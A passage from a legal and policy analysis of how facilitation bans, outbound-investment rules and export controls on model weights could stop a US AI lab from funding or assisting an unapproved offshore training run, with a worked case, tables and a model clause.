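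Giving up citizenship is slow and costly. Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S* reported that executives said it would not be easy to do overnight, and that many had families and assets in the United States. In January 2026, GMT Eight's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* reported that Yin planned to sell some of his AMEC shares to pay taxes on his change of nationality.

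Once Yin was no longer a US person, however, the US-person rule stopped applying to his work in China. AMEC had kept its chairman and his experience. Of the five Americans in the table, only Huang clearly stopped working for the company. A person-based rule can deprive a foreign company of American staff only while they remain US persons. An AI researcher in California on a temporary visa could lose that status much more easily than Yin did, just by moving abroad.

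AMEC is one company, though, and its best-known executives had large shareholdings or long careers to protect. Less senior Americans may have left Chinese firms without anyone announcing it. According to leaked chats mentioned by Pandaily, American teams at several Chinese chipmakers were about to leave and projects would stall, but the chats came from a single Twitter account.

### The equipment controls that came with the staff rule

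The effect of losing American staff is hard to measure because, in October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the US-person limits in the same rule as controls on advanced chips, computers and chipmaking equipment. It also required licences for more foreign-made items going to 28 Chinese entities already on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. A Chinese plant could lose its American engineers, its supply of American spare parts and its next order of machines within two weeks.

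None of the published figures separates these effects. Whalen reported in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in fourth-quarter sales, but the company attributed the loss to the export restrictions generally. ASML's estimate of 5 percent also covered all the US measures, and some of it may have come from customers who delayed lithography orders because they couldn't get American machines to use alongside ASML's.

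The equipment controls could bias the evidence either way. If a plant's output fell because it ran out of spare parts, an observer might wrongly blame the loss of engineers. But a plant that could not install new machines also needed fewer engineers, which would make the lost staff seem less important than they were. A cleaner test would need a plant that lost its American staff but kept access to American equipment, and none of the plants in these accounts clearly fits that description.

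The episode is still some guide to how N would fare. ASML could continue much of its Chinese business because it already had experienced staff outside the United States, and AMEC kept most of its prominent Americans, who changed roles or, in Yin's case, nationality. N would have an easier time than either if it had an experienced team before the hypothetical duty took effect. The chip rule gave companies five days' notice, while L and N could spend months preparing for a run that lasts 58 days.

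N would have more trouble if it depended on a few Americans for work its own staff had never done. Toolmakers train many engineers to service the same machines, but only a few people may know how to keep a training run of 2×10^26 operations stable. If all of them were US persons and stayed out, N might waste much of the $280 million or delay the run until it hired someone with that experience.

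## Could such clauses stop a lab from funding or directing an offshore team?

If N already has a team that can manage a large run, it needs little from L except the $280 million. A copy of the facilitation ban would forbid L to pay, but a copy of the knowing-direction ban would not. Lawmakers choosing which ban to attach to the hypothetical duty on training runs would therefore have to decide whether they cared more about stopping Americans from funding offshore runs or from directing them.

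### What each clause would cover

The table applies three clauses to the worked case. The facilitation clause is a copy of sections 560.208 and 560.417 of the Iran regulations. The knowing-direction clause is a copy of section 850.303 of the outbound rule, and the clause in the last column is a copy of section 850.302, that rule's duty on US parents. L owns no part of N except where noted.

| What L does | Facilitation | Knowing direction | Duty over controlled foreign entities |
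|---|---|---|---|
| Buys shares in N or lends it money | Yes, if the money is for the run; disputed if it is for general use | No | Only if L gets more than half the votes |
| Prepays a data centre for N's compute | Yes; disputed if L paid before the duty began | No | No |
| Guarantees N's debts | Yes, if the debts pay for the run | No | No |
| Approves the run | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Has its US staff direct N's research every week | Probably | Disputed | No |
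| Refers the project to N | Probably | No | No |
| Changes its policy so that N no longer needs L's approval | Disputed | No | No |

The duty on US parents has almost no effect here because L is not N's parent. A facilitation ban covers every row, at least arguably, so lawmakers who adopted it would not need a separate ban on direction. They might still prefer the direction ban if they wanted to avoid covering banks, cloud companies and junior staff.

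OFAC's examples of forbidden credit involve loans made specifically for Iranian business, so L could try to avoid a similar ban by labelling its money "for general corporate purposes". How well this works depends on N's other funds. If N has $50 million of its own and L adds $300 million, N could not have paid for the run without L, and L would struggle to claim it didn't know what the money was for. If N already had $400 million, the regulator would need emails or a contract to link L's money to the run. A guarantee of all N's debts raises the same question.

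L could pay a Norwegian data centre directly and let N use the machines. L would still be financing the run, even if no money reached N. But if L paid a month before the hypothetical duty took effect, its payment for the 139 million accelerator-hours would be lawful. The Code of Federal Regulations applies the Iran ban "notwithstanding any contract entered into" before the embargo began in May 1995. The same words in a rule on training runs would stop L from making further payments for N under an old contract. The Norwegian company, which is not a US person, could probably still deliver what L had already paid for in full.

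If L owned the data centre, the regulator might not need a facilitation clause. The hypothetical duty forbids L to conduct an unapproved run, and L may be conducting a run that its own machines perform, even if N's engineers type the commands. Congress could settle that question by defining "conduct".

**Approval and weekly direction.** Whether L's staff can "direct" N depends mostly on the words "exists when" in section 850.303. The U.S. Department of the Treasury wrote that the necessary authority "exists when" a US person has one of the listed roles at the foreign company, and L's researchers hold no post at N. The regulator could answer that "exists when" does not mean "exists only when", and that someone whose instructions N always follows effectively has executive responsibilities. L probably has the better argument, because the Treasury deliberately removed senior advisers from the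 clause. The regulator's case would be stronger if L could withhold its next payment whenever N ignored the advice.

Most of the weekly instructions would also come after N had started the run, too late for section 850.303 to cover them.

A person can breach a facilitation ban without having authority over the offshore team, so L's weekly calls would probably breach it. The Iran regulations exempt personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value", but expert advice on a $280 million run is plainly valuable. They also exempt existing information, such as a published paper, but not business consulting or material that an American creates to order. A separate law on training runs would include these exemptions only if Congress wrote them in.

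If the referral rule proved too narrow to cover a research project, the regulator could rely instead on the general verb "facilitate". It would have a good argument if L had cancelled the run because it had no approved safety case and then sent N the plan.

The rule on policy changes mainly concerns affiliates, and N is not one. If L had a contractual veto over N's runs and waived it to let this run go ahead, the regulator would do better to call the waiver an approval than a policy change. If L never had a veto, it has made no policy change for the rule to cover.

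### If L owns 60 percent of N

Suppose L buys 60 percent of N's voting shares. N is now a controlled foreign entity, and L must take all reasonable steps to stop the run. The duty applies even if N pays for the run from its own revenue and no American takes part. A facilitation ban might miss that case, because simply holding shares does not help with any particular run. L's votes would normally let it replace N's directors, so L would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps if the run was still going in its seventh week.

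However, L could keep most of the benefits of ownership and still avoid the duty, because the outbound rule's test depends on votes. A company counts as a parent only if it holds more than 50 percent of the votes in another company or on its board. L would fall outside the test if it split the votes evenly with a Canadian partner or held 60 percent of the equity in non-voting shares. A loan that L could convert into 90 percent of N's shares would presumably not count until L converted it. L could also lend money with N's shares as collateral and take them only if N defaulted, which might happen after the training run had finished.

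Putting another company between L and N helps L less than it might expect. The outbound rule attributes all of a subsidiary's votes to its parent, so if L owns 60 percent of a Dutch company that owns 60 percent of N, L counts as holding 60 percent of N. Its economic share is only 36 percent. Where L does not control the company in between, the rule multiplies the holdings. If L owns half of the Dutch company, which owns 80 percent of N, L's indirect holding is

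0.50 × 0.80 = 40 percent,

and L is not N's parent. If L also holds 15 percent of N directly, the rule adds the two figures, and the total of 55 percent makes L the parent.

The Iran rule on foreign subsidiaries is a better model for this part of the law, because its threshold of half the equity would cover both the even split and the non-voting shares. A regulator could apply the rule's broader test of control to the convertible loan if L used its right to convert as a threat.

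### If L owns 20 percent and pays for the compute

Now suppose that L owns 20 percent of N, has no officer or director there, and pays the data centre's whole bill. L's stake is far too small to make it N's parent. Shareholders do not normally vote on training runs, so nobody at L has directed this one. L could therefore lawfully pay the bill under a copy of section 850.303 but not under a copy of section 560.208.

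Copying the whole outbound rule would still leave this gap. If Congress also banned US investment in any company that conducts an unapproved run, the ban would cover L's purchase of shares. But the rule treats a loan as an investment only if the lender gets something like a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors, and paying a data centre on N's behalf is not a loan to N. L would have to do without its 20 percent stake, which might have cost a few million dollars, but could still spend $280 million on the run.

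### AI bills and draft treaties that ban assistance

The closest match in Congress is Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would forbid a US person to "conduct, attempt or conspire to conduct, or aid and abet in conducting" AI research or development in China, for a Chinese company or university, or in collaboration with one. A separate section would ban Americans from knowingly lending to or holding an interest in Chinese organisations that do AI research and also help with military programmes, surveillance or human rights abuses.

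The first ban could be broader than it looks, because it forbids Americans to "aid and abet" the research itself. A court could read that as a facilitation ban with no counterfactual test, even though a Chinese lab that did its own research would commit no offence under the bill. The bill also counts any company that a US person controls as a US person, which would cover N in the 60 percent variant. Because N is not Chinese, the bill would still not stop its run unless N used a cluster in China or worked with a Chinese organisation.

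The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action on it after its introduction in January 2025 (*Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, 2025).

The Sanders-Casar bill would affect training anywhere in the United States, not just work with China. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026), its pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. L's run would use 20 times that many. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill would ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, but none of those verbs means paying someone else to develop it.

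A prosecutor's strongest tool would be the penalty that Sanders and Casar propose for anyone who attempts to "circumvent" the bans. Paying N to do a run that L is banned from doing looks like circumvention. But L could say that it chose N for its researchers or its cheap electricity, and a prosecutor might then have to prove L's purpose. OFAC has a similar rule against evasion, but it also uses a facilitation ban, which is useful because it applies whatever the helper's motive.

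Other bills may follow in the Congress that opens in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk-management framework. A facilitation clause might be attached to such a law, though divided government makes the law's scope and timing uncertain.

Draft treaties contain the most explicit language on assistance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement led by the United States and China. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would bar states from assisting banned AI research, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching,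 publishing". The online version, *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, has almost the same list.

Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long so that nobody can escape the ban by splitting the work between countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

This wording would still need national laws behind it. The assistance ban binds states, and a government that fails to notice L's payment has not obviously "assisted" anything. The ban also covers research into better methods, while training runs fall under *Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft. That article forbids states to conduct runs above 10^24 operations or to permit them by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but it does not mention funding a run elsewhere. The United States could stop every large run in Nevada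 and leave L free to pay for one in Vancouver, unless someone invoked the draft's general promise not to permit activities that advance toward superintelligence.

If Canada had also joined, it would have to stop N itself, and L's payment would matter much less. An assistance clause is therefore most useful against teams in countries that stay out. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's first article doesn't require members to enforce the ban on non-members, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to do so. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also relies on states promising not to develop AI systems above a set amount of computation.

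None of these proposals clearly bars a US lab from funding a training run in a friendly country. A drafter would have to build that ban from the sanctions and investment rules.

### A model clause for training runs

A clause to accompany the hypothetical duty could read:

1. No US person, wherever located, may directly or indirectly approve, direct, finance, guarantee or materially assist a foreign person's training run if the US person knows, or has reason to know, that the run will exceed 10^26 operations without an approved safety case. This applies even under a contract that predates this section.
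2. Financing includes paying for or supplying computing capacity. Runs that contribute to the same model count as one run.
3. A US person assists a run by giving up a right to approve it, or by passing on a project, research plan or reservation of computing capacity for it.
4. A US person that holds at least half of a foreign person's votes or equity, or controls it by other means, must take all reasonable steps to prevent such a run.
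5. Clerical work, reporting and advice against a run are not assistance. A US person who works for a foreign person does not breach this section if she takes no other part in the run.
6. The regulator may license any of these acts, singly or by class.

The verbs come from the Iran clause, with two changes. The first adds "direct", because L's most useful contribution after money would be its researchers' judgement, and naming direction explicitly avoids an argument about whether advice is facilitation. The second replaces "facilitate" with "materially assist" to exclude trivial help, although courts would have to decide what is material. The word "indirectly" covers payments through a third party, such as a Swiss foundation that passes L's money to N.

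A drafter could instead put all the banned acts into the main duty. Section 560.206 of the Iran regulations bans any "transaction or dealing" related to certain trade with Iran, and defines those words to include financing, approving and guaranteeing. A duty that banned every dealing related to an unapproved run would need no separate clause about foreign persons. But it would also cover selling electricity to N's data centre, which is one reason to prefer a shorter list of banned acts.

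Strict liability would be too harsh because many of the people who help with a run cannot see how large it is. If N rented machines from a US cloud company through ten accounts, the company might not know that they served a single run. A "reason to know" standard would protect the company if it had asked sensible questions. The Treasury's guidance on the outbound rule would help a regulator judge that, since it counts deliberate avoidance of information and evasive answers from the other side as signs of knowledge. A cloud company that rented N 100,000 accelerators for 58 days and never asked what they were for would have little defence.

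The clause specifies two facts, the size of the run and the missing safety case, rather than whether a US person "could lawfully" conduct it. An American therefore couldn't claim ignorance of the duty as a defense. The clause still contains the counterfactual test, because those two facts would make the run illegal if a US person conducted it.

The threshold has to match the one in the main duty. A higher threshold would let Americans help foreigners with runs they could not do themselves, and a lower one would stop them from helping with runs they could lawfully do at home. N could also split the work into three stages of about 7×10^25 operations, each below the threshold, so the second paragraph adds related runs together. Scher and colleagues address a related gap by defining a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are later stages that adjust an existing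 model.

The third paragraph adapts OFAC's rules on policy changes and referrals. It drops the requirement that the foreign company be an affiliate, so it would apply if L waived a veto over N. It also names research plans and reservations of computing capacity. Supplying weights or code could also count as assistance, but that raises separate problems about publication and export controls.

Unlike the Treasury's rule, the recusal rule lets an American argue against a training run. Recusal would not help lab L, because L cannot recuse itself from a run it has paid for.

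Licences are meant for help that the regulator wants, such as safety tests on a foreign model before its developer continues training. They could also protect Americans who already worked for a foreign lab when the law took effect and could not easily leave. A licence for a whole class of activity would save small organisations from having to apply for their own.

### Research offices and joint projects abroad

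One objection is that such a clause would interfere with ordinary research. US companies have done AI research abroad for decades. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Meta opened an AI lab in Paris in 2015, and Microsoft opened its Beijing research lab in 1998. US companies also work with independent foreign firms. In 2024 Microsoft invested €15 million in the French AI company Mistral and agreed to supply it with computing capacity for training.

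Under the model clause, Google's parent company would have to stop an unapproved run in London. But it could obtain one safety case for a run by its British and American staff, so the clause would add little to the burden the main duty already imposes. Mistral is a harder case. If it planned a run above 10^26 operations that was lawful in France, Microsoft could not supply the machines unless Mistral obtained approval in the United States or Microsoft obtained a licence. An American engineer at Mistral would also have to stay out of the run. France could reasonably complain that the United States was regulating a French company through its suppliers and staff.

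Hawley's bill shows how much ordinary work such a clause could ban if its scope isn't limited. The bill has no computing threshold, and it defines AI to include any automated system that uses computation to inform decisions or interact with people. An American statistician might breach it by writing a paper on hospital waiting times with a colleague at a Beijing university. Most of the AI work at Microsoft's Beijing lab would also breach it.

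A high threshold answers much of the objection. At the prices assumed for L's run, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, which few university projects could afford. In 2022 the US company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a project in which about a thousand researchers from many countries trained a language model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and its developers trained it on about 366 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

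6 × 1.76×10^11 × 3.66×10^11 ≈ 3.9×10^23 operations,

or about 1/250 of the threshold. Americans could help with a repeat of BigScience without a licence.

But the threshold also exempts some capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4×10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. Both figures are about a twentieth of the threshold or less, so an American could have funded either project under the model clause. Training methods also get more capability from the same computation each year, so a fixed threshold would exempt stronger models over time. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 for their ban partly for this reason. A threshold that low would make the clause cover many more foreign projects, which would strengthen the objection.

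The exemption for clerical work protects accountants, recruiters and office managers who have no influence on a training run. But it would also let L lend N its entire back office. N would then need to hire only researchers and engineers, which might save it months. A drafter could limit the exemption to work that does not further the run, as OFAC did for Sudan, but then every payroll clerk would have to determine whether her work furthered it.

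Nobody knows how many projects abroad would need a licence. Representative Eugene Vindman's AI Sovereignty Act would help answer that by requiring the Department of Commerce to report within 240 days on where critical AI work is moving and which foreign partners US groups have (congress.wiki, *AI Sovereignty Act*, 2025). The House referred the bill to committee when he introduced it in September 2025.

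The regulator could reduce the number of applications by licensing all joint work with allied countries. That would satisfy France, but it would also let L fund N, because Canada would surely be on the list. A narrower licence could cover only runs that the host country has reviewed for safety. N would not qualify, since Canada does not restrict the run in the worked case. The regulator would then have to decide which countries' reviews were good enough, and a government whose reviews it rejected might retaliate against US labs in its territory.

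## Could such clauses keep weights, code and know-how from the team?

Besides money, L could give N the weights of an earlier model, the code it uses to manage large training jobs, advice from its engineers, or paid access to its current models. A copy of the facilitation ban would clearly cover all of this help except some of the advice and access, which L could dispute. A copy of the knowing-direction ban would cover almost none of it. Export controls instead restrict the item itself, whoever sends it.

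| What L supplies | Facilitation | Knowing direction | Would a control on the item work better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | Yes, if N uses them for the run | No | Yes, because it would also bind foreign holders |
| Unpublished training code | Yes, if N uses it for the run | No | Perhaps, though the code is hard to define |
| Advice from L's staff | Probably | Only if the adviser has authority at N | No |
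| Paid access to L's models | Probably; disputed for an ordinary subscription | No | Unclear, because the weights stay with L |

### Weights as a substitute for money

A training run can start from an existing model's weights, which saves repeating the computation that produced them. Suppose L has lawfully trained a model with 9×10^25 operations, just under the hypothetical threshold, and sends N the weights in a file that might fit on a single hard drive. N then needs only 1.1×10^26 operations to reach the planned total. At the prices assumed earlier, N's bill falls from about $280 million to about $153 million, and L has in effect contributed $125 million of computation.

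N's part of the work still exceeds 10^26 operations, so it fails the counterfactual test and a facilitation clause would cover L's gift. But the clause would bind only US persons. If L had lawfully sent the weights to a Norwegian partner for some other purpose, the partner could pass them to N without breaching the clause. An export control can follow an item after it leaves the United States, so the Norwegian partner would need a licence too.

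The United States briefly had such a control on paper. In January 2025, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List of restricted goods, software and technology. BIS said the entry covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers had not published the weights. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, so L's planned model would have been over it and the earlier model just under.

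Along with the entry, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended US jurisdiction to some weights made abroad, depending on the plant that produced them. A data centre in Norway full of US-designed chips could have met that condition, so N might have needed a US licence to send its own weights to a third country. The control covered moving weights but not training them, so N could have finished its run and used the model in Vancouver without seeking permission.

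L probably could have sent N weights above the threshold as well, because the rule had a licence exception for companies from close US allies, including Canada. BIS designed the control to keep advanced models away from adversaries, not to stop a lab from moving its work to a friendly country.

### Is the control on weights still in force?

Entry 4E091 is no longer law, but its status was confusing for 18 months. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

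A year after the announcement, Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a formal rulemaking removed it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. In May 2026, therefore, the law still required a licence to export the most advanced closed weights, but Commerce had told its staff to ignore the requirement.

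On 19 November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule that removed both 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal and notes that BIS kept some of the old rule's provisions on chips. The rule takes effect before the public has commented on it, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text.

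As of December 2026, no entry on the control list is specific to model weights. L's unpublished weights are probably still subject to the export regulations, but L would not normally need a licence to send them to Canada. BIS could still require one if it objected to a particular recipient or use. For the hypothetical duty on training runs, Congress would have to create a new control. If that control copied the exception for allies, it would let the weights go to N.

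A new control would also not stop weights from coming *into* the United States. L is paying for the run because it wants the finished model, and importing a model does not require an export licence.

### Published code and open weights

Section 734.7 of title 15 excludes published technology and software, except some encryption code, from the export regulations. Material counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, a conference or a website. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has published them, which is why 4E091 was limited to closed models.

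L could use the exclusion by posting its training code on a public website and letting N download it. L would not need an export licence, even if emailing the same code privately would have required one. A facilitation charge would also be hard to make, because L would have helped everybody equally, and OFAC's examples concern help with a particular transaction. The charge would be stronger if L had posted the code the week before N's run and told N where to look.

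Commercial interest would deter L from publishing the code more than the law would. Code that keeps 100,000 accelerators working on one job is valuable, and publishing it would also give it to L's competitors. L could avoid that by transferring the code privately to N, but the exclusion does not protect a private transfer.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. If N started from weights that were already public, a regulator would have to target something else, such as N's chips or money.

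Congress could try to close the gap by banning publication, but that would raise a free speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody can learn a method by reading billions of numbers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. To avoid this dispute, a drafter could exempt publication to the general public and cover only private transfers. L could then lawfully help N by publishing the material, though this would also help L's rivals.

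### Know-how and foreign nationals

Under section 734.13 of title 15, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer can release technology by showing someone a document or explaining it aloud. Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons here, so the rule separates foreign persons from others in nearly the same way as the definition of a US person.

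A facilitation clause stops binding the visa holder when she moves from California to Vancouver, and she can then tell N whatever she remembers. If a technology control covered L's unpublished training methods, she would need a licence to take them to Canada or pass them on there, because the control would apply to the information wherever it went. To that extent, a technology control is stronger than a person-based rule.

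But the control list has no entry for the methods of training large models, and writing one would be difficult because it would have to separate L's secrets from the general skill any engineer acquires on the job. If the entry covered only documents and code, N could hire the engineer for what she knows. If it covered skill, she would need the government's permission to change employers. L could also release her from her confidentiality agreement, which is normally the main legal barrier to her telling N those secrets.

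A technology control could also disrupt L's own work. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reports that the directive applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for every user.

The directive concerned finished models, not training methods, but a lab that had to keep its training code from every colleague on a temporary visa would similarly have to reorganise its teams or stop the work. A facilitation clause would not require the lab to withhold its code from them, because it would restrict what L did for N, not who could read L's code in San Francisco.

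A clause on assistance therefore works better for advice. It would cover an American at L who spent an hour on the phone helping N recover a failing run, and the regulator wouldn't have to classify what she said.

### The May 2025 statement on support for AI training

Part of US export law already applies to Americans who help foreigners train models. On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department dropped the rule on weights, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on chips and services for AI training, drawing on the broad definition of "support" it had used against Chinese chip plants.

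According to the statement, a US person may need a licence to provide any support, or perform "any contract, service, or employment", for AI training if two conditions hold:

- The US person knows that the work will or may assist training for a party headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The US person also knows that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or user, or help with weapons of mass destruction.

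The statement applies the same conditions to sending advanced chips to a data centre and to changing the use of chips already there. It sets no minimum amount of computation, so a small model could count. It also warns exporters against deliberately staying ignorant of the facts to avoid a licence. A foreign company that trains such a model may end up on the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist, even if it has broken no US rule.

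Suppose N trained a model for a Shanghai company that supplied China's military intelligence service. An American engineer who knew this would need a licence to tune N's software, even if she was junior. If the Shanghai company wanted a model to answer questions from online shoppers, the second condition would normally not be met. In the worked case, N trains the model for L, so neither condition is met and L's staff can help without a licence.

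Removing the two conditions would turn the statement into something close to a facilitation ban on training. BIS probably could not do that alone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports and, in GAO's summary, "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons". Those activities mainly involve weapons and foreign military, security or intelligence services. An unapproved training run in Vancouver is not obviously one of them, so Congress would have to add it.

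Later changes have been about hardware. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, reported guidance from 31 May 2026 that companies headquartered in China need licensed chips even for their operations in other countries. The November 2026 rule extended the controls to rented computing. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know provides companies from China or another listed country with more than 12 million units of computing power on BIS's scale of chip performance. That is equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

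The new control has no condition about weapons or military intelligence. Holland & Knight says it can also apply when the data centre's customer comes from an unlisted country but is training a model for a Chinese company. If N trained such a model on its 100,000 accelerators, its data centre would be far over the limit. But the firm's list of the rule's significant changes includes nothing on advice or other support from US persons, so the May 2025 statement probably still reflects BIS's position on such support.

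### The exemption for informational materials

If a president used emergency sanctions powers instead of a new law to impose a facilitation clause on AI training, L would have a defence that export law does not offer. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which grants those powers, has since 1988 barred presidents from using them to regulate trade in informational materials "directly or indirectly". Congress broadened the exemption in 1994, and section 1702(b)(3) of title 50 now protects "any information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films and compact disks. The exemption does not cover espionage or some exports that the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons.

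OFAC reads the exemption narrowly, as covering only material that already exists in full when the transaction takes place. That excludes substantial changes to existing material and work made to order. The Iran regulations also exclude software that the export regulations control. On this reading, L could not write N a plan for the run or send its unpublished code.

L's argument would be strongest for weights, because the file exists before L sends it and the statute covers information in any format. The government could answer that weights are closer to a machine than to a book, because N would run them rather than read them. No court has clearly settled the question.

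Courts have sometimes read the exemption more broadly than the government wanted. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the restrictions would indirectly regulate the exchange of informational materials. The president had framed them as limits on business transactions with the app's Chinese owner. L could rely on those decisions if a sanctions order banned services that carry information, including answers from an AI model. But those cases involved users exchanging videos with the public, and N would be buying technical help for a single project.

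The exemption limits only the president's powers under that Act. If Congress enacted the hypothetical duty in a new statute with its own facilitation clause, section 1702(b)(3) would not apply unless Congress copied it into that statute. Without it, only the First Amendment would protect the exchange of information.

### The Griffith prosecution

The best-known case on whether sanctions cover technical advice is that of Virgil Griffith, an American programmer who lived in Singapore and worked for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In April 2019 he spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang, although the State Department had refused him permission to travel there. Prosecutors in New York charged him with one count of conspiring to violate US sanctions by providing services to North Korea.

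Griffith asked the court to dismiss the charge. His lawyers argued that he had given a general, unpaid talk using information anyone could find online. They said the talk was not a service, and that both the exemption for informational materials and the First Amendment protected it.

Judge Kevin Castel refused to dismiss the indictment in January 2021. He found it sufficient and left the question of what Griffith had actually provided for trial. The ruling established that a defendant can't end such a case early just by calling his advice information. Because it only decided whether the case could proceed, it didn't establish that a lecture on public information is a service.

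Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021, as his trial was about to begin, and in April 2022 the judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. According to the Justice Department, besides giving a talk, he had discussed how North Korea could use cryptocurrency to evade sanctions, planned a transfer of cryptocurrency between North and South Korea, and tried to recruit other Americans to help.

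Griffith pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether the talk alone would have been a crime, and no appeals court decided how far the exemption extends. The charge was conspiracy, so his guilt depended on what he had agreed to do, and prosecutors did not need a ruling that each thing he said in Pyongyang was a service.

L's engineers would have a weaker defence than Griffith in one respect. Their advice to N would be private, specific to one training run and drawn from unpublished work, so they could hardly describe it as a general lecture. Their defence would be stronger in other respects, because Canada is not under an embargo and helping a Canadian company is normally lawful. The charge against Griffith also rested on a ban on services to a whole country, and the hypothetical duty includes no such ban.

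A constitutional challenge would still be possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. The law left people free to advocate independently for those groups. The government could similarly defend a ban on private advice to N as a limit on coordinated help that does not restrict public debate. L would reply that the Court relied heavily on the dangers of terrorism, and that a Canadian company doing lawful research is not comparable.

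### Buying research labour from a model

So far, N has needed people to supply know-how. Paid access to L's models could replace some of them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

The figure is hard to apply to N. If a quarter of N's work could go to a model without extra supervision, 30 researchers could do the work of about 40. But Anthropic's supervisors are among the most experienced in the field, and N may be short of such people. A model that leads routine experiments well might also be of little use when a run of 2×10^26 operations becomes unstable, which is when N would most want an American expert. The company that produced the rating also sells the product, and used it to produce the rating. The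 figure suggests that model access can replace some staff, but it doesn't show how many.

Selling this access would be a service in the ordinary sense, but whether that matters depends on the clause.

**Facilitation.** If L set up a dedicated system to manage N's run, it would be facilitating the run, just as it would by sending engineers. An ordinary subscription is less clear, because L might have thousands of corporate customers and N might use the model for payroll as well as for training. The subscription is like a general-purpose loan in that respect. If the regulator connected the subscription to the run, L could face a penalty under strict liability, but under the model clause only if it had reason to know what N was doing.

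**Knowing direction.** L would not direct N by selling it access, even if N followed every suggestion the model made, and the model itself is not a US person. An American executive at N who approved whatever the model suggested would still be directing the run herself.

If Congress banned services for unapproved runs, the ban would cover L's sale to N without any argument about what "facilitate" means. The May 2025 statement also uses the word "service", but it would apply only if N's work met its conditions on military use and foreign customers.

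**The duty on US parents.** If L controlled N, cutting off N's access would be one of the reasonable steps a regulator would expect.

Export controls are a poor fit for model access because N sends questions and receives answers while the weights stay on L's servers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to take a similar view of cloud computing, advising that selling computing capacity was outside the export regulations because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for some data centres. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority to do this, since the agency had earlier supported a bill that would grant it, the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law.

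The directive to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that the Commerce Department was willing to restrict access to a model anyway. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls it the first known use of export-control powers of its kind. Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5 and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic complied, so the episode is better evidence of what the department will demand than of what a court would allow. The directive was also much broader than N's case would need. It blocked every foreign national, while a regulator trying to keep L's models from N's training run would want to block only one use by one customer.

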